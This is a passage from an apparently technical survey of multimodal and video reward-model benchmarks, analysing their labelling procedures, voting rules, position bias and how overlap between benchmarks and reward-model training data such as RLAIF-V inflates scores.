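Three professional annotators, paid $85 an hour, then compared each remaining pair without knowing which model had produced which output. They rated both outputs on criteria such as faithfulness to the instructions before giving an overall preference. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu et al., 2026) describes a seven-point preference scale, but the form in its supplement lists six options. The scoring rule also fits a six-point scale: ratings of 1 and 2 count as votes for one output, 3 and 4 as ties, and 5 and above as votes for the other.

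The team dropped ties, near-ties and pairs with strong disagreement, which left 3,000 of about 5,900 pairs. Annotators agreed on these 95.6% of the time. Hu and colleagues contrast human agreement of over 90% with the judges' lower accuracy, but the comparison favors people because the team had already removed many of the pairs that annotators disagreed on.

The reasoning problems have known answers, so annotators assessed each solution on its own instead of comparing pairs. Every chosen solution has the right answer, and none of the three annotators found a major error in its reasoning. The rejected solution has a wrong answer in 676 pairs. In the other 324, its answer is right, but all three annotators found a major error in its reasoning. For those 324, a judge can't pick the better solution by solving the problem and comparing final answers, though it can for the knowledge pairs in the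 first Multimodal RewardBench.

With the published subgroups combined, Gemini 3 Pro scores about 82% when the rejected answer is wrong and 74% when only the reasoning is flawed. GPT-5 scores about 71% and 69%. So most of Gemini 3 Pro's lead on this task comes from pairs that a good problem-solver could decide without reading the reasoning.

Judges also favour solutions that contain images. When only one solution has images, GPT-5 is right 88% of the time if the annotators preferred that solution and 39% of the time if they preferred the plain-text one. The benchmark contains 144 of the first case and 153 of the second, so a judge that always chose the solution with images would score just under 50% on them.

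For the final scores, each judge evaluates every pair in both orders, and the two verdicts count separately, so a judge that changes its choice with the order gets half credit for that pair.

In the three generation tasks, more than half the pairs compare two outputs of the same model. The leading judges score about 5 to 13 points lower on these than on pairs from different models. Outputs of one model probably differ less in quality, and the judge can't use a stronger model's style as a cue.

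### How agreement varies by source

A single figure for a task hides large differences between the sources of its prompts. For image editing, the supplement gives these results:

| Source of prompts | Pairs | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu-Edit | 329 | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| DreamBench | 242 | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Multi-image editing (new) | 178 | 68.5% | 71.1% |
| Text-heavy editing (new) | 114 | 84.6% | 83.3% |
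| RISEBench | 84 | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| HQ-Edit | 53 | 79.2% | 72.6% |
| All editing pairs | 1,000 | 74.9% | 73.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy varies by 16 points. It does best on edits that add text, where misspelled words are obvious. GPT-5 leads on three of the six sources, but Gemini 3 Pro leads overall because a third of the pairs use Emu-Edit prompts. Without those pairs, GPT-5 would lead by half a point.

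Scores don't vary this way on interleaved generation, where Gemini 3 Pro gets between 76.1% and 76.8% on all four sources, though one source has only 28 pairs and a margin of error of about 16 points either way. For reasoning, the supplement gives scores by source only for the open models. The largest, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 76.1% on the 137 pairs from MuirBench and 30.6% on the 37 from V*. When results differ this much, their average is a poor guide to how the judge would do on a new source.

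### Benchmarks and reward models built from votes

Hu and colleagues found that reward models trained on human preferences did poorly on the text-to-image pairs. The best of them, HPSv3, scored 60.2%, less than Qwen3-VL-32B, a judge without that training. They suggest that several of these reward models learned from images made by older generators and transfer badly to images from newer ones.

Arena, which runs a website where visitors vote on competing models' outputs, has since reported a better result. Its AutoEval system uses reward models trained on those votes to estimate a new model's ranking before enough people have voted. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates the launch to July 30. The text-to-image reward model was trained on more than three million pairs and, by Arena's account, beats the next-best model of its kind on Multimodal RewardBench 2 by more than nine points. If that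 model is HPSv3, which scores 60.2%, Arena's model scores about 70%, close to GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro.

The result fits the explanation about outdated training data, since Arena keeps collecting votes on current models. But Arena also used a very large training set, and its announcement does not separate the two effects. The test is at least partly out-of-distribution for Arena's model, because Hu and colleagues used different prompts and their annotators were paid workers rather than website visitors.

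GenAI-Bench also uses votes of this kind and covers image generation, image editing and video generation. VideoGen-RewardBench covers only generated video, with about 26,500 pairs that people ranked on several criteria, including overall quality. According to Wu, MJ-Bench tests judgements of generated images on match with the text, safety, image quality and social bias. MJ-Bench-Video extends this approach to generated video.

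### VideoRewardBench: questions that one model got wrong

VideoRewardBench again uses written answers, this time about videos. It has 1,563 pairs of answers on 1,482 videos from ten existing benchmarks. For questions with a fixed answer, Zhang and colleagues first had a strong model reply without the video and dropped every question it got right, since a judge wouldn't need the video for those. Then they showed Qwen2-VL-7B the video and dropped the questions it answered correctly.

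The team built the pairs differently for each type of task. In 413 short perception pairs, the chosen answer is the correct option and the rejected answer is an incorrect one, with no human annotation. For 516 knowledge and reasoning pairs, the team followed Multimodal RewardBench in pairing a correct and an incorrect solution from the same commercial model. For 283 open-ended perception questions, annotators compared answers from different models. When a prompt had several comparisons, the team discarded the most clear-cut one. The 351 safety pairs match a harmful reply with a harmless one of similar length.

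On the short perception pairs, choosing between the answers is almost the same task as answering the question, and the filter kept only questions that Qwen2-VL-7B got wrong. Of the 28 judges, 23 scored below 50% on these pairs, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.9%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the filter selects challenging questions, but selecting questions that one model gets wrong would also push similar models below chance, as it did in VL-RewardBench.

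The team excluded public video preference data that developers use for training, and introduced no training set of its own.

### VURB and its case against earlier benchmarks

*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced VURB, a benchmark of 2,100 pairs in which both answers contain long written reasoning. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and three versions of Qwen3-VL, answered questions from eight video benchmarks, and a small language model compared their final answers with the answer key. The team then paired right and wrong answers whose lengths differed by less than 25%. Three annotators checked whether the reasoning supported the final answer, which reduced 2,450 pairs to 2,100. The paper gives the average length as 1,143 tokens, but its table of statistics lists the same figure as the average word count of the chosen answers.

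They criticise earlier video benchmarks for being small, lacking step-by-step reasoning and judging each pair only once, which leaves scores open to position bias.

The complaint about size is fair for MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which has 25 video pairs by their count, but weaker for VideoRewardBench. VURB has a third more pairs than VideoRewardBench but less than a third as many videos (440 against 1,482). Its 445 pairs on long videos come from at most 68 recordings, so they provide less evidence than 445 independent pairs would. The shared prompts in MM-RLHF-RewardBench cause the same problem.

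Wei and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the answers in VideoRewardBench lack reasoning. Their own comparison table lists 35.9% of the answers as having reasoning, and the knowledge and reasoning categories make up 33% of the pairs. The difference in length is real, since the answers average only 104 words.

However, long answers don't guarantee that a benchmark tests how well a judge evaluates reasoning. In every VURB pair, one final answer is right and the other wrong, so a capable judge can solve the question and ignore the reasoning. The annotators also removed answers whose reasoning and result conflicted, such as a right answer reached by faulty steps. A judge would have to read the steps in those cases, and Multimodal RewardBench 2 deliberately includes 324 such pairs.

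VideoRewardBench shuffles the two answers once per pair, so a model that prefers the first answer gains no systematic advantage. Relying on a single judgement is still open to criticism, because repeated votes can change the results. When Zhang and colleagues increased the votes per pair from one to nine, with about half in reverse order, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 10.6 points and R1-Reward gained 14.3.

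VURB's voting rule creates a problem of its own. A pairwise judge gives eight verdicts, with the order of the answers shuffled at random, and gets credit only if it picks the chosen answer more often than the rejected one. A tie of four votes each counts as wrong. A judge that tosses a coin therefore succeeds with probability

$$\frac{\binom{8}{5}+\binom{8}{6}+\binom{8}{7}+\binom{8}{8}}{2^8}=\frac{93}{256}\approx 36\%.$$

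Wei and colleagues compare all models with a baseline of 50%. This is correct only for discriminative models, whose scores don't vary between votes. With two votes, a model that guesses at random succeeds 25% of the time. Part of the rise in accuracy between two votes and eight may therefore come from fewer ties rather than less position bias.

The rule also favours discriminative models. VideoDRM, a discriminative model that Wei and colleagues trained, scored 63.8%, while GPT-5.2 scored 62.9%. Giving half credit for tied votes could easily reverse that order.

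Differences in set-up can affect scores far more than the voting rule does. On VideoRewardBench, Zhang and colleagues measured a macro average of 56.9% for LLaVA-Critic-7B and 38.4% for R1-Reward, while Yang and colleagues measured 14.7% and 61.2% for the same models. In Yang and colleagues' test, LLaVA-Critic got only 1.4% of the safety pairs right. Poor judgement alone would rarely produce so low a score, so most of its verdicts were probably unreadable. Wei and colleagues copied the 38.4% figure for R1-Reward into their own comparison.

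VURB comes with a training set, VUP-35K, built by nearly the same recipe. Its 35,000 pairs use questions from other collections, and a model replaced the human annotators. But the two Qwen3-VL-8B models that generated all the answers in VUP-35K are among the five that generated answers for VURB, and the same small model checked both sets against the answer key. VURB is therefore partly in-distribution for a reward model trained on VUP-35K.

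VideoDRM, which was trained on VUP-35K and image preferences, scored 11.4 points higher on VURB than Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it started from. Its macro average on VideoRewardBench was 63.3%, only 1.3 points above the 62.0% that Yang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-VL-8B. The larger gain on VURB could come from source overlap between the training data and the benchmark, but the set-ups also differ, and VURB's tie rule lowers the starting model's score. VideoRewardBench is not fully independent of VURB, because both draw on Video-MME, MVBench, MMVU and VSI-Bench, which supply 1,088 of VURB's pairs.

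### MR²Bench-Video: rankings from crowd votes

Yang and colleagues built the video counterpart of MR²Bench-Image from about 94,000 crowd judgements. Nineteen models answered 497 questions about 489 videos, and people compared the answers in pairs. These judgements can contradict one another. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits all three judgements.

To rank the answers to each question, the team represented the votes as a graph, with an arrow between two answers for each recorded preference. An algorithm removed arrows until no loops remained, which reduced the total from 57,998 to 45,036, and then listed the answers in an order consistent with the remaining arrows. The standard test measures best-of-4 accuracy on 495 questions.

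The procedure makes the rankings consistent but not necessarily correct. Nineteen answers form 171 pairs, and each question received about 189 judgements, an average of about 1.1 per pair. The algorithm removed 22% of the arrows, some of which may have recorded correct judgements.

The scores are close. GPT-5 reached 50.1%, Qwen3-VL-32B 49.9% and Yang and colleagues' own four-billion-parameter reward model 50.7%. Gemini 3 Flash, which they tested separately, reached 52.3%. With a margin of error of more than four points, the benchmark can't rank these models. Either the judgements are hard for all of them or errors in the labels limit how well any judge can do. Measuring how often new annotators pick the top-ranked answer would help to tell which. Yang and colleagues plan to release the benchmark and the reward model's weights, but they don't mention a training set made from the same votes.

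### Omni-RewardBench: preferences stated in words

In all the benchmarks above, one answer counts as better for everyone. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches a written criterion to each pair of answers, and the judge must say which answer is better by that criterion. The preferred answer in the same pair can therefore change with the criterion.

Omni-RewardBench has 3,725 preference pairs across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Four of its nine tasks ask for text in reply to text, an image, a video or a sound clip. Another four ask for an image, a video, a sound or a 3D object based on a description, and the last is image editing. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs. They discarded 23% of the examples for invalid criteria and a further 15% for conflicting preferences.

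A harder version of the test lets the judge declare a tie, so choosing at random among the three options gets a third right. On this version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.5%, the best result among existing models, and the open model Gemma 3 27B scored 65.1%.

Jin and colleagues also published a training set of 317,000 pairs. About 248,000 of these were taken mostly from existing preference datasets. The other 69,000 come with written criteria like those in the benchmark, except that GPT-4o wrote them. Two sources, HPDv2 for generated images and VLFeedback for questions about images, appear in both the benchmark and the training set.

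The training set also shares sources with other benchmarks. It includes 2,944 pairs from EvalMuse, which also supplied the prompts for 390 of the 1,000 text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. The two may have no examples in common, because Multimodal RewardBench 2 used only test portions.

The table compares the five main benchmarks, including whether their builders also made training data by a similar process:

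| Benchmark | Size | Basis of the labels | Control for answer order | Training data from a similar process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 pairs | Three paid annotators; answer keys for reasoning | Both orders, counted separately | None |
| VideoRewardBench | 1,563 pairs | Answer keys and three annotators, depending on category | One random order | None |
| VURB | 2,100 pairs | Answer keys, with a human check of the reasoning | Majority of eight votes; ties count as wrong | VUP-35K |
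| MR²Bench-Video | 495 questions, 4 answers each | About 94,000 crowd judgements, made consistent by an algorithm | Depends on the judge | None announced |
| Omni-RewardBench | 3,725 pairs | Three doctoral students, following written criteria | Single pass | Omni-RewardData |

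## How do a benchmark and a reward model's training data come to share a source?

Preference labels for answers about images are expensive, so people who build benchmarks and people who train reward models often take them from the same public datasets. The benchmark and the training data may contain the same pairs with the same labels, or they may share no examples but have been produced by the same procedure. The usual remedy is to delete training examples that match the benchmark, which doesn't address the second kind of overlap.

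### From identical pairs to shared methods

The closest overlap occurs when the same preference pair appears in both the benchmark and the training data. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 released pairs, or 26%, also appear in RLAIF-V. A reward model trained on all of RLAIF-V has therefore been trained on the images, questions and answers in those pairs. Its training data also includes the benchmark's labels for them, because VL-RewardBench kept the labels of its source datasets.

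A benchmark's image and question can also appear in the training data with other answers. VLFeedback has four answers to each prompt, which form six pairs. Suppose a benchmark uses answers A and B, and a developer deletes that pair from the training data. Five pairs about the same image remain, and four of them include A or B. If the labels rank A above C and C above B, a discriminative reward model will tend to score A above B even if it was never trained on that pair.

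A repeated image reveals less about a benchmark's answers when the question is different. Li, Fan and colleagues report that their training captions share no prompts with their benchmarks, but share 0.1% of images with Multimodal RewardBench. Training on an image doesn't teach a model which of two new answers about it is better, though it may help if the model has already learned what the image contains.

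Even when a benchmark's images and prompts are new, the same models may have generated its answers and those in the training data. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, generated answers for both VL-RewardBench and MM-RLHF. GPT-4o-mini generated answers for both VL-RewardBench and the training data of DT2IT-MRM, a discriminative reward model from Zhang and colleagues' paper of the same name, though only some of the training answers came from it.

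How much this matters depends on how developers form the pairs. Zhang and colleagues object that the chosen answers in MM-RLHF often come from the stronger models, so a reward model may learn to prefer those models' style. In their own data, one randomly chosen model wrote all the candidate answers for each prompt, much as in Multimodal RewardBench's knowledge and maths pairs, except that when every candidate scored badly, a commercial model wrote a better answer.

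A benchmark and a reward model's training data can also be linked more loosely by a shared labeller, which may be a group of annotators, a written rule or an AI model. In RLAIF-V, open models judge how faithful each answer is to the image by breaking the task into parts. VL-RewardBench includes pairs from RLAIF-V but leaves out those that this procedure mislabelled. A judge that reproduced all of the procedure's verdicts, including its mistakes, would therefore score 100% on the RLAIF-V pairs in the benchmark.

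GPT-4o drafted the labels for the benchmark's reasoning pairs and also helped produce the training data for several reward models. For *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write out its reasoning for about 200,000 public preference pairs and trained their judge to imitate it. They then used reinforcement learning on only the pairs where GPT-4o had failed to reach the given label or needed more than one attempt, which may have undone some of the imitation. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers of another model, Skywork-VL Reward, used GPT-4o to relabel all the open preference data they had collected.

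A benchmark and a reward model's training data are most loosely linked when they share only a method of producing the worse answer. POVID, for example, injects errors into correct descriptions. Two POVID pairs can have different images, descriptions and errors, but the worse answer in both is an altered copy of the better one. A reward model can learn to recognise the alteration.

Li, Fan and colleagues show why for a simple case, a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model. Write $d$ for the difference between the model's internal representations of the chosen and the rejected answer, and $w$ for the weights of the scoring layer. With an ordinary penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, the best weights satisfy

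$$w^* = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\, w^{*\top} d)\, d\big],$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that scales score differences in the loss. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\, w^{*\top} d)$ is the probability that the layer misorders the pair. The weights are therefore proportional to an average of the differences between chosen and rejected answers, in which the pairs the layer still gets wrong count most. If altered answers share some trace of the editing, that trace is part of $d$ and enters the weights together with the factual error.

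The equation idealises the training, and the optimiser that Li, Fan and colleagues used does not solve exactly this problem. But one of their experiments is consistent with it. They trained a scoring layer to rank human captions above model-written captions of the same images, and it scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. The two kinds of caption differed in author, length and style as well as in accuracy, and the layer had evidently learned differences other than accuracy.

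Zhang and colleagues, citing POVID, make a similar complaint that reward models trained on error-injected data learn the pattern that separates edited answers from originals, and then generalise poorly. Benchmark pairs taken from POVID can't reveal this weakness because they contain the same pattern.

### What deleting duplicates can fix

Deleting duplicates removes identical pairs. It also removes shared prompts and images, provided that the developer deletes every training pair with the same image and question and not just the exact pair. A comparison of text alone is unreliable for this. A generic request to describe the image will match thousands of unrelated examples, while a reworded question about the same photograph may match none. (A later section covers methods for finding matches.)

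Deleting a benchmark's pairs from the training data doesn't remove the overlap in writers, labellers or methods of making the worse answer. For example, removing 326 of RLAIF-V's 83,132 pairs leaves 99.6% of the dataset, all labelled by the same procedure as the removed pairs. Held-out tests, such as those on ShareGPTVideo, have the same limitation.

To break these looser links, a developer has to leave the whole source out of training or test on a benchmark built from other sources. VideoRewardBench is such a benchmark for models trained on public video preference data. For their reasoning category, Li, Wei and colleagues chose MMMU-Pro and MathVerse partly to reduce the risk of contamination, and had new solutions written. But those solutions still share writers with other datasets.

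A shared method is not always a fault. Human annotators labelled RLHF-V, and a reward model that learns from them to notice invented objects has learned something useful, for which a benchmark should give credit. But a model could get the same score by learning the annotators' habits, and test pairs from the same source can't distinguish the two.

### Which reward models train on the benchmark's sources?

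The table shows which of four reward models were trained on MM-RLHF and on the five preference datasets behind VL-RewardBench. For Yang and colleagues' Molmo2-4B reward model, the numbers are prompt counts, and each prompt has two or more ranked answers.

| Source dataset | DT2IT-MRM | Molmo2-4B reward model | R1-Reward | BaseReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | Yes | Yes (63,448) | Yes | Yes, within R1-Reward's data |
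| WildVision | Yes | Yes (7,198) | Not named | Not named |
| POVID | Yes | Yes (17,184) | Not named | Not named |
| RLAIF-V | Yes | Yes (64,097) | Unclear | Yes (about 83,000 pairs) |
| RLHF-V | Not named | Not named | Unclear | Unclear |
| MM-RLHF | Yes | Yes (16,321) | Yes | Yes, within R1-Reward's data |

The entries for R1-Reward come from *BaseReward*, which reused that model's 200,000 training pairs and names three of their sources. One is "RLHF-V", but the citation is to the RLAIF-V paper, so the name could refer to either dataset. *BaseReward* introduces the list with "including", so WildVision and POVID may also be sources.

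BaseReward shows how a source can enter training data unnoticed. It was trained on seven datasets with about 2.8 million pairs, two million of them from a collection called MMPR v1.2. VLFeedback and MM-RLHF are not listed among the seven, but both are included in the R1-Reward data. A complete map of shared sources would also have to trace the contents of MMPR v1.2 and of LLaVA-Critic, a collection that supplied 56,635 prompts for the Molmo2-4B model. Zhang and colleagues point out that parts of BaseReward's training data are unavailable, so outsiders can't fully trace its sources.

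Only Zhang and colleagues say that they removed "overlapping samples". They give no method or count, and the samples could be pairs, prompts or images. Neither *BaseReward* nor Yang and colleagues mention removing any.

Yang and colleagues publish how many prompts they collected from each dataset and how many they used. They used every prompt they collected from POVID, WildVision and MM-RLHF, so any benchmark examples in that data were also used in training. They used 77% of the prompts from RLAIF-V. If they had drawn these at random, they would have included about 250 of the 326 pairs shared with VL-RewardBench. The real number may differ, since they gave some kinds of task more weight. The four VL-RewardBench sources they name supplied 151,927 of the model's 436,435 training prompts, or 35%.

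All four models trained on MM-RLHF, so MM-RLHF-RewardBench is in-distribution for each of them, even if the developers left out its 46 prompts.

Datasets from the same source can have different labels. Before training on the five public datasets, Zhang and colleagues had several reward models vote on each pair. Among the pairs where the vote went against the label, they reversed the labels of the half with the strongest disagreement. They then filtered the data with their own reward model and other judges. Their version of RLAIF-V therefore differs from the public one and probably has fewer errors.

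### How overlap changes a score

When some of a benchmark's pairs overlap with a model's training data, the model's overall accuracy combines two different results. Write $s$ for the share of pairs that overlap, $a_o$ for the accuracy on those pairs and $a_c$ for the accuracy on the clean subset, the pairs that remain when the overlapping ones are removed. Then

$$A = s\,a_o + (1-s)\,a_c.$$

In the following example, the overlap between VL-RewardBench and RLAIF-V is real, but Judges F and G and their results are invented. Only Judge F was trained on RLAIF-V.

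| | Overlapping pairs (326) | Clean subset (921) | All pairs (1,247) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge F | 313 correct (96.0%) | 617 correct (67.0%) | 930 correct (74.6%) |
| Judge G | 241 correct (73.9%) | 682 correct (74.0%) | 923 correct (74.0%) |

Judge F ranks first, although it is seven points worse on pairs it has not seen, because it gains 72 pairs on the overlapping part of the benchmark and loses only 65 on the rest. At these accuracies, F ranks first whenever the overlap exceeds about 24% of the benchmark.

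The overlapping pairs count for less in the macro average than in overall accuracy, where their weight is 26%. VL-RewardBench puts RLAIF-V in its hallucination category, so the 326 pairs should make up 44% of that category's 749 pairs. That category is a third of the macro average, so the overlapping pairs count for 14.5% of it. If each judge's accuracy on clean pairs were the same in every category, F would have a macro average of about 71% and G would lead with 74%.

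For other sources, the macro average increases the bias from shared training data. VLFeedback and WildVision supplied all the general pairs, and each of those pairs counts for more in the macro average than in overall accuracy.

RLAIF-V is one of five preference datasets that together supplied 930 of the 1,247 released pairs, so a model trained on all five without removing the shared pairs could have seen 75% of the benchmark. Since $s$ differs between models, two models may have reached the same total in different ways.

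The gap between $a_o$ and $a_c$ for a single model does not measure the effect of familiarity, because the overlapping pairs may be easier. If they are, a model that had never seen them would show a gap too. Judge G provides that comparison in the example.

### The Skywork data and RewardBench

Developers of text-only reward models faced this problem earlier. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) combined public datasets into about 82,000 preference pairs and trained two reward models on them, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters. In October 2024 the larger model ranked first on the leaderboard of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

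The RewardBench team told a reward model's developers, who were still writing their paper, that about 5,000 of their training prompts might also be in the benchmark. The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only the opening marker of a conversation and letting it write the user's question. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them. This was plausible because some RewardBench prompts come from Alpaca, a dataset that many developers use for training. If so, the prompts entered Magpie Ultra because Llama had memorized them, without anyone copying them.

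Liu and colleagues then ran a script from the RewardBench team that looks for shared runs of words, between 7 and 13 words long. They removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and counted again. They also checked two other widely used training sets:

| Training data | Training prompts that match RewardBench | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, before cleaning | 5,402 | 673 |
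| Skywork, after cleaning | 445 | 460 |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

After cleaning, the number of matching training prompts fell by 92%, but the number of affected benchmark prompts fell by only 32%. Before cleaning, there were about eight matching training prompts for each affected benchmark prompt. The cleaning removed most of these repetitions, but many benchmark prompts still had a match in one of the other datasets. A developer who reported only the drop in matching training prompts would make the data look much cleaner than it was.

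Liu and colleagues retrained both models on the cleaned data, which had about 77,000 pairs. Anyone who expected the overlap to have inflated the scores would have predicted a fall. Instead, both averages rose:

| RewardBench category | 8B, before | 8B, after | 27B, before | 27B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
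| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

The paper says that scores rose in every category except Chat, but this is true only of the smaller model. The larger one improved slightly in Chat and lost 1.5 points in Chat Hard.

Their explanation is that many of the removed pairs conflicted with the preferences in RewardBench. Other results in the paper make this plausible. When they filtered the original data for quality and kept 66,000 pairs, the larger model's average rose from 93.8 to 96.3 and the smaller one's from 92.5 to 94.9. If removing poor pairs can add about two and a half points, it could easily offset a small loss from removing familiar prompts.

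The script matched prompts, but Magpie Ultra's answers to them were new. Llama 3.1 405B wrote five answers to each prompt, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored them to select the best and the worst. The Skywork models had therefore seen some of the benchmark's questions but not its pairs of answers or its labels, so they still had to compare unfamiliar answers.

The result shows that a large number of matching prompts does not prove that a score is inflated. The scores stayed almost the same when Liu and colleagues removed every pair with a matching prompt, including the 445 that the cleaning had left, so those remaining matches were evidently not inflating them.

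The retraining result does not show that the overlap had no effect. The retraining used a validation set to decide when to stop, so more than the data changed. The paper also gives only one score per model and does not report how much scores vary between training runs, which matters when the difference is only half a point. A better control would have removed the same number of Magpie Ultra pairs without matching prompts.

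The averages also mix affected and unaffected prompts, which can hide a drop on the affected ones. Suppose affected prompts make up a fifth of the score, and cleaning lowers a model's score on them by two points but raises it by 1.125 points on the rest. The total changes by $0.2 \times (-2) + 0.8 \times 1.125 = +0.5$, about what Liu and colleagues observed. Separate scores for the 673 affected prompts would have shown whether this happened.

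The Skywork case is therefore weak evidence about VL-RewardBench and RLAIF-V. The overlap between those two datasets includes both answers and the label, so training a reward model on a shared pair means training it on the exact comparison that the benchmark tests.

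## How much does training on a benchmark's source raise the score?

A reward model fully fine-tuned on RLAIF-V gains roughly two to five points of overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench from the pairs the two datasets share. Other comparisons show gaps of 20 points or more between benchmarks that draw on a model's training data and benchmarks that don't, but in most of them something besides the source also changed.

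### The audit of RLAIF-V and VL-RewardBench

The estimate of two to five points is based on results that Li, Fan and colleagues published in October 2026. To compare their scoring layers, trained on altered captions, with models trained on RLAIF-V, they first searched each training set for benchmark images. They reduced every image to a 256-bit fingerprint and treated two images as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most 10 bits. They also searched for identical prompts. They found the 326 overlapping pairs in VL-RewardBench and 18 in Multimodal RewardBench.

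On the 326 pairs, models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored about 80%, while models not trained on it scored between 60% and 64%. On the clean subset of 921 pairs, the fine-tuned models scored no higher than the others.

Li, Fan and colleagues trained three reward models based on the two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, each on 15,000 pairs. In one, they trained everything except the image encoder. In the other two, they froze the vision-language model and trained only the 2,048 weights of a scoring layer.

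| Training pairs | What training changed | All 1,247 pairs | Clean subset (921) | Overlapping pairs (326), calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Everything but the image encoder | 73.5% | 72.7% | 76% |
| RLAIF-V | Scoring layer only | 66.0% | 67.2% | 63% |
| Altered captions | Scoring layer only | 70.9% | 74.7% | 60% |

The accuracy on overlapping pairs can be calculated from the paper's scores on all pairs and on the clean subset. The fully fine-tuned model got 73.5% of all 1,247 pairs right, or about 917, and 72.7% of the 921 clean pairs, or about 670. It therefore got about 247 of the 326 overlapping pairs right, or 76%. The paper quotes 80%. Rounding can shift the 76% by only about 0.3 points, so it doesn't explain the difference, but the 80% may include fine-tuned versions of larger models.

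The fully fine-tuned model gets 33 more pairs right overall than the altered-caption layer. It gets 51 more right on the overlapping part of the benchmark and 18 fewer on the rest, a pattern similar to that of the hypothetical Judge F in the previous section.

Leaving out the overlapping pairs lowers the fully fine-tuned model's score only slightly, from 73.5% to 72.7%. This drop understates the effect of familiarity, because the overlapping pairs are harder. The RLAIF-V scoring layer scores 4.6 points lower on them than on the clean subset, and the altered-caption layer scores 14.5 points lower, but the fully fine-tuned model scores 3.0 points higher. Its accuracy on the overlapping pairs is therefore 7.6 points higher than expected from the RLAIF-V layer's results, and 17.5 points higher than expected from the altered-caption layer's. Since these pairs make up 26% of the benchmark, this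 adds 2.0 or 4.6 points to the overall score, depending on which layer is used for comparison.

The 2.0-point figure may be too low because the RLAIF-V layer learned from the same source. The 4.6-point figure is probably too high because the clean subset favors the altered-caption layer. If all 326 overlapping pairs belong to the hallucination category, as the benchmark's construction suggests, the altered-caption layer got about 92% of the other 423 hallucination pairs right, compared with 82% for the RLAIF-V layer. The subset is clean for models trained on RLAIF-V, but some of those 423 pairs come from POVID, which shares a method with the altered captions.

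These results do not show which of the two models is the better judge. If their errors were independent, the 95% margin on the difference between them would be about 3.5 points on all pairs and 4 points on the clean subset. The fully fine-tuned model leads by 2.6 points overall and trails by 2.0 points on the clean subset, and both differences are within those margins. The gap of 15 to 16 points on the overlapping pairs is well outside its margin of about 7. The evidence for a gain from familiarity is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the ranking, although each result comes from a single training run.

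### Why only the fully fine-tuned model gained

The two RLAIF-V models trained on the same number of pairs, but only the fully fine-tuned one did unusually well on the overlapping part, even though it made fewer passes through the data. It trained for 400 steps of 256 pairs, or about seven passes, while the scoring layer trained for 200 steps of 1,024 pairs, or nearly 14.

The likely reason is that a scoring layer has little room to store which answer was better for a particular photograph. It has only 2,048 weights, which come from a kind of average over all the training pairs, as explained in the previous section. A model that can adjust its internal representations has far more room. The RLAIF-V layer also fit its own source poorly, scoring close to chance on held-out pairs.

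This protection may not extend to larger models. At 32 billion parameters, a frozen model scored higher on VL-RewardBench with the RLAIF-V scoring layer than with the altered-caption layer, though the RLAIF-V layer did worse at every smaller size. Li, Fan and colleagues note that the RLAIF-V layer's training data and the benchmark share source images. This overlap can't fully explain the result, since it exists at every size. The paper doesn't report a clean-subset score for the 32-billion-parameter model with the RLAIF-V layer.

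It's also unclear how much of the fully fine-tuned model's gain came from memorising individual pairs. Its 15,000 training pairs are a sample of less than a fifth of RLAIF-V. The paper says the 326 benchmark pairs overlap "the RLAIF-V training set", which could mean this sample or the full dataset. If it means the full dataset, a random sample of that size would contain about 59 of the 326. Getting all 59 right would be about 22 more than expected at the scoring layer's accuracy, but the observed gain was 43 pairs. The rest would have to come from something more general, such as training on other questions about the same images or learning patterns in RLAIF-V's labels.

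The audit shows that training on RLAIF-V raises accuracy on RLAIF-V pairs, but not that the model has to see those exact pairs. On held-out RLAIF-V pairs, the fully fine-tuned model scored 63.7%, 8.6 points above the scoring layer. Its advantage was 13 points on the overlapping benchmark pairs, whose labels people had checked. Wrong labels in the held-out set could explain the smaller advantage there, because they shrink the measured difference between two models. If about one in six held-out labels were wrong, a true difference of 13 points would be measured as 8.6.

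Fine-tuning on RLAIF-V also helped on Multimodal RewardBench, where the fully fine-tuned model scored 68.6% and the scoring layer 57.7%. The 18 overlapping pairs make up 0.4% of that benchmark, so they could explain less than half a point of the difference. Some of what the model learned from RLAIF-V evidently applies to other material.

### Results by training source and benchmark

Zhang and colleagues trained separate reward models on four public datasets to compare them with their own DT2IT-MRM data. The results show how the training source affects the score on each benchmark. The figures in brackets are differences from the score of a model trained on the same number of DT2IT-MRM pairs.

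| Training data | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF (50,000 pairs) | 51.2% (−24.7) | 75.7% (−2.3) | 94.7% (+17.6) |
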